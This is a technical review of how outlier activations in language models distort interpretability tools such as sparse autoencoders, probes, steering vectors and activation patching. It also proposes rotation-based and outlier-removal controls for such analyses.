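A penalty on strength should favour the single feature, since the strengths add up to 10, 12.5 and 16.7. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised the share of recurring features among the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent and hardly changed the reconstruction. But features only partly aligned with the spike still made up 73 percent of the top 50, so the penalty mostly made these features recur more reliably instead of replacing them with a single feature.

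Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the first component before encoding and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. The benefit for interpretation is less clear, since written descriptions of the top features predicted their activity better in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5-7B but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers that used 20 features were about as accurate as before. Even with the remedy, only 44 to 68 percent of all features recurred, so outliers explain little of the general instability.

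### What developers do before training

Published training reports describe several ways to prepare the activations:

- **One scale per layer.** Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, centre the vectors and divide all of them by one root mean square. This makes layers comparable but leaves a spiking token as dominant within its layer as before.
- **One scale per token.** OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 give every token's vector the same length. *ScopeSAE* (2026) does nearly the same and also divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its normalised vector.
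- **Dropping long vectors.** The developers of *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of autoencoders for seven Qwen models, left out extreme vectors but did not give the cutoff.
- **Whitening.** This rotates the vectors to their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. Unlike standardising each coordinate, it also shrinks an outlier that lies between the axes.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Whitening raised the accuracy of single-feature classifiers from about 75 to 81 percent but lowered explained variance by about 4 percentage points. Two other measures of interpretability improved for autoencoders with a strength penalty but not for TopK ones. Whitening enlarges every weak direction, including those that hold mostly noise, which may explain the poorer reconstruction.

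Delisle and Tan compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The errors in the table are the share of variance outside the first component that each method misses. The last column is the model's loss when it runs on the rebuilt vectors.

| Preparation | Error, all tokens | Error, ordinary tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond centring | 32% | 28% | 2.50 |
| First component handled separately | 20% | 24% | 2.47 |
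| One scale per token | 47% | – | 2.66 |
| Long vectors dropped in training | 25,329% | 34% | 2.87 |
| Whitening | 20% | 23% | 2.46 |

An autoencoder trained on data that excludes spikes fails badly on them, so anyone using it has to exclude the same tokens. When Delisle and Tan tested one Qwen-Scope autoencoder on Qwen3-8B, its error was 102 percent, worse than always returning the average vector. After they excluded the longest 0.8 percent of vectors, the error fell to 24 percent.

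Leaving out only the first token reduced the first component's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. So it is safer to select tokens by the length of their vectors than by position.

Explained variance can also be misleading when comparing methods. Poduval and colleagues trained autoencoders on the part of each layer's activations that an earlier layer does not predict. In Pythia-1.4B, these autoencoders explained less variance than ordinary ones at every sparsity, but the model's loss was lower with them when each autoencoder received undisturbed activations.

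### Do learned features line up with coordinates?

There is little direct evidence on whether learned features align with the outlier coordinates. The 2024 comparison of Adam and gradient descent on children's stories mentioned early signs that they do, but gave no figures. In 2026 Delisle and Tan measured alignment with the first principal component instead. Five of their ten autoencoders had one or two features with a squared cosine of at least 0.6 to it. Where a massive activation supplies that component, these features probably lie near the spike coordinates too. The result doesn't show whether the thousands of other features align with those coordinates.

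The kurtosis of each feature's direction would be a simple test of whether features align with the basis, since a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3. A higher value would not show that the alignment comes from the model, because the autoencoder is usually trained with Adam too, and Adam could align the features by itself. Training a second autoencoder on randomly rotated activations would separate the two causes. If the alignment comes from the model, the features should rotate with the activations and lose their high kurtosis.

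### Principal components and probes

Outliers often account for the first few principal components. Chakraborty and colleagues checked for this by clipping the five most variable coordinates at three standard deviations and recomputing their measures. On average, the largest coordinate accounted for 9 percent of the variance and the top five for 19 percent. Delisle and Tan found much larger shares for a single component, probably because they chose different layers and tokens.

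A linear probe predicts a property of the input from a weighted sum of coordinates, and its training usually penalises squared weights. A coordinate that varies 30 times as much as the others needs a thirtieth of the weight for the same effect, so its penalty is 900 times smaller. *Grounding Probes* (2026) standardises each coordinate for this reason.

Probes that use the difference between two group means have no such penalty but are even more sensitive to outliers. Suppose 100 coordinates differ by 0.5 between the groups, and one uninformative outlier has a standard deviation of 30. The informative coordinates separate the groups' scores by 100 × 0.5² = 25. With 100 vectors per group, the outlier's mean differs between the groups by about 4 by chance, so it adds noise of about 4 × 30 = 120 to each score.

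*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a probe that picks out which of several answers a model internally treats as correct. Guessing gives about 25 percent accuracy. On Gemma 3, the probe's accuracy was 38.9 percent with the raw activations and 73.5 percent after standardising them. From the raw result alone, one could have concluded that the model hardly represented the answer.

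### Steering and patching

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behavior. They often compute it by averaging the differences between pairs of activations, so a few very long differences can determine its direction. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) rescaled every difference to the same length before averaging. On Gemma 3 27B, this improved steering for 12 of 20 concepts and made it worse by more than a point for none. The method's usual diagnostic did not transfer to Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, where the differences varied less in length. Gemma 3 27B also had the largest activations in the survey by Chen and colleagues, but this does not show that outlier coordinates made the differences long.

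Outliers also change how much effect a given steering vector has. In the earlier example, an ordinary token's vector has a length of about 13, and the spiking token's has a length of about 2,236. A steering vector of length 10 is nearly as long as the first but less than half a percent of the length of the second, and the next normalization layer preserves that proportion.

Raising the outlier of 60 in the earlier example by 10 percent makes every other coordinate about 5 percent smaller after the norm. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) encountered this problem when predicting average vectors from layer to layer. Holding the outliers at their usual values gave a modest improvement.

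Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies patches that produce vectors the model would never compute itself. Massive activations make such vectors easy to produce. If one prompt has a start marker and the other doesn't, patching by position can overwrite a spiking token with an ordinary one. The model may then fail because it has lost its attention sink, regardless of what the patch was meant to test. Shangwen Sun et al. found that spiking tokens are nearly identical after normalisation, so patching one onto another will usually do nothing.

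The library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched vector when its distance from ordinary ones, measured in standard deviations along every direction, exceeds a cutoff, which is 2 by default. A typical Gaussian vector with d coordinates lies at a distance of about √d, so a cutoff of 2 makes sense only if one first divides the distance by √d.

Outliers can also lead researchers to patch the wrong features. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model between "is" and "are" by patching five features chosen from the top 50. With the ordinary ranking, the success rate was 0 percent in both Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B. After they excluded features aligned with the first component, it rose to 31.9 percent in Pythia-1.4B but only 4.2 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

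### Reading single coordinates as neurons

Reading one residual coordinate as if it were a neuron has worked in a few cases. Coordinate 275 tracked uncertainty in a small GPT-2-style model, and channel 894 helps trigger the spike in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These coordinates carry broad information about the context or position, not a concept such as a city or a colour. The outliers that Macocco and colleagues studied mostly push the model towards predicting common words, and in some models they have no clear function. A coordinate's size is a poor guide to its function because it can be large and constant, or large because many features contribute to it.

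Claims about small sets of coordinates need a comparison with chance. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) reduced a probe to 107 of 5,376 coordinates, and a linear classifier using only those coordinates was right on 39 of 48 questions. Because there are more coordinates than questions, a search can find a good subset by luck. Repeating the pruning on a rotated copy of the activations would show whether the original axes are special.

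Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, report that a learned direction keeps most of its steering effect when cut to 51 to 54 percent of its coordinates, but not after a random rotation. They consider this consistent with a privileged basis. However, the kept coordinates held 95 percent of the direction's squared length, and a random Gaussian direction needs 55 percent of its coordinates for that, so the learned direction is hardly more concentrated than a random one. They also rotated the direction without rotating the activations, which turns it into an unrelated direction.

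### Privilege tied to content

Some 2026 work uses "privileged" for directions that have a special function, whether or not they align with coordinate axes. In forum posts and the preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), Guda takes the output head's row for the predicted token, removes that direction from the activations, and sorts what remains by variance across prompts.

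Three of the findings are weaker than they look:

- The prediction direction makes an angle of 84 to 87 degrees with the main axes of variation. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically makes an angle of 89 degrees with a single axis and 87 degrees with a space spanned by 14 axes, so an angle close to 90 degrees is unsurprising.
- The most variable part has only about four effective dimensions, however wide the model is. But the prompts came in 14 groups, and at most 13 directions can separate 14 group averages. Guda also found that the number grows with the variety of the prompts.
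- Scrambling the most variable part changed the first generated word or word piece in 64 percent of prompts, while scrambling random directions changed the text only after about 23 tokens on average. Scrambling directions with more variance also moves the vector further, so a fair comparison would match the distance moved.

Guda cites the paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic presented in July in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The paper averages, over many texts, how a small change in a layer's vector h affects the final vector. The result is a matrix J, and the head H turns Jh into a score for each token the model might produce now or later. The paper calls the associated directions "mechanistically privileged" because they interact with more of the model's weights than other directions do.

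This is a different property from a privileged basis. Rotating the model leaves the scores HJh unchanged, because J rotates along with h and H. It also leaves Guda's angles and variances unchanged. Both lines of work could therefore be right about which directions matter without being evidence for or against a privileged basis.

### A control for any analysis

Three repeats of an analysis can show whether outliers or the axes are responsible for its result. They can be run on the recorded activations alone, without modifying the model.

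| Repeat the analysis after | If the result stays the same | If the result changes |
|---|---|---|
| randomly rotating all activations | it does not depend on the axes, though outliers may still dominate it | the model's features line up with the axes, or the method treats coordinates separately |
| replacing the most extreme coordinates with their means | the outlier dimensions are not responsible | the result relies on variation in those few coordinates |
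| leaving out tokens with very long vectors | it holds for ordinary tokens | it partly or mainly describes massive activations |

The rotation must apply to everything in the analysis that uses stream coordinates, including steering directions and weight matrices. Several random rotations are better than one, because a method that gives a different answer for each may simply be unstable. For the second repeat, a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen coordinates shows how much change to expect from removing any coordinates. For the third, a reasonable cutoff is ten times the median length, which Delisle and Tan used.

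Any probe needs retraining after each change to the activations. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point about removing single directions, after which an old probe may fail even though a new one can still recover the information.

The outcomes are most informative in combination. A result that holds under rotation but disappears without the top coordinates depends on a strong direction that happens to lie near an axis. A result that changes under every rotation but holds in the other two repeats would suggest that ordinary features line up with the coordinates, provided the method itself does not favour the axes.
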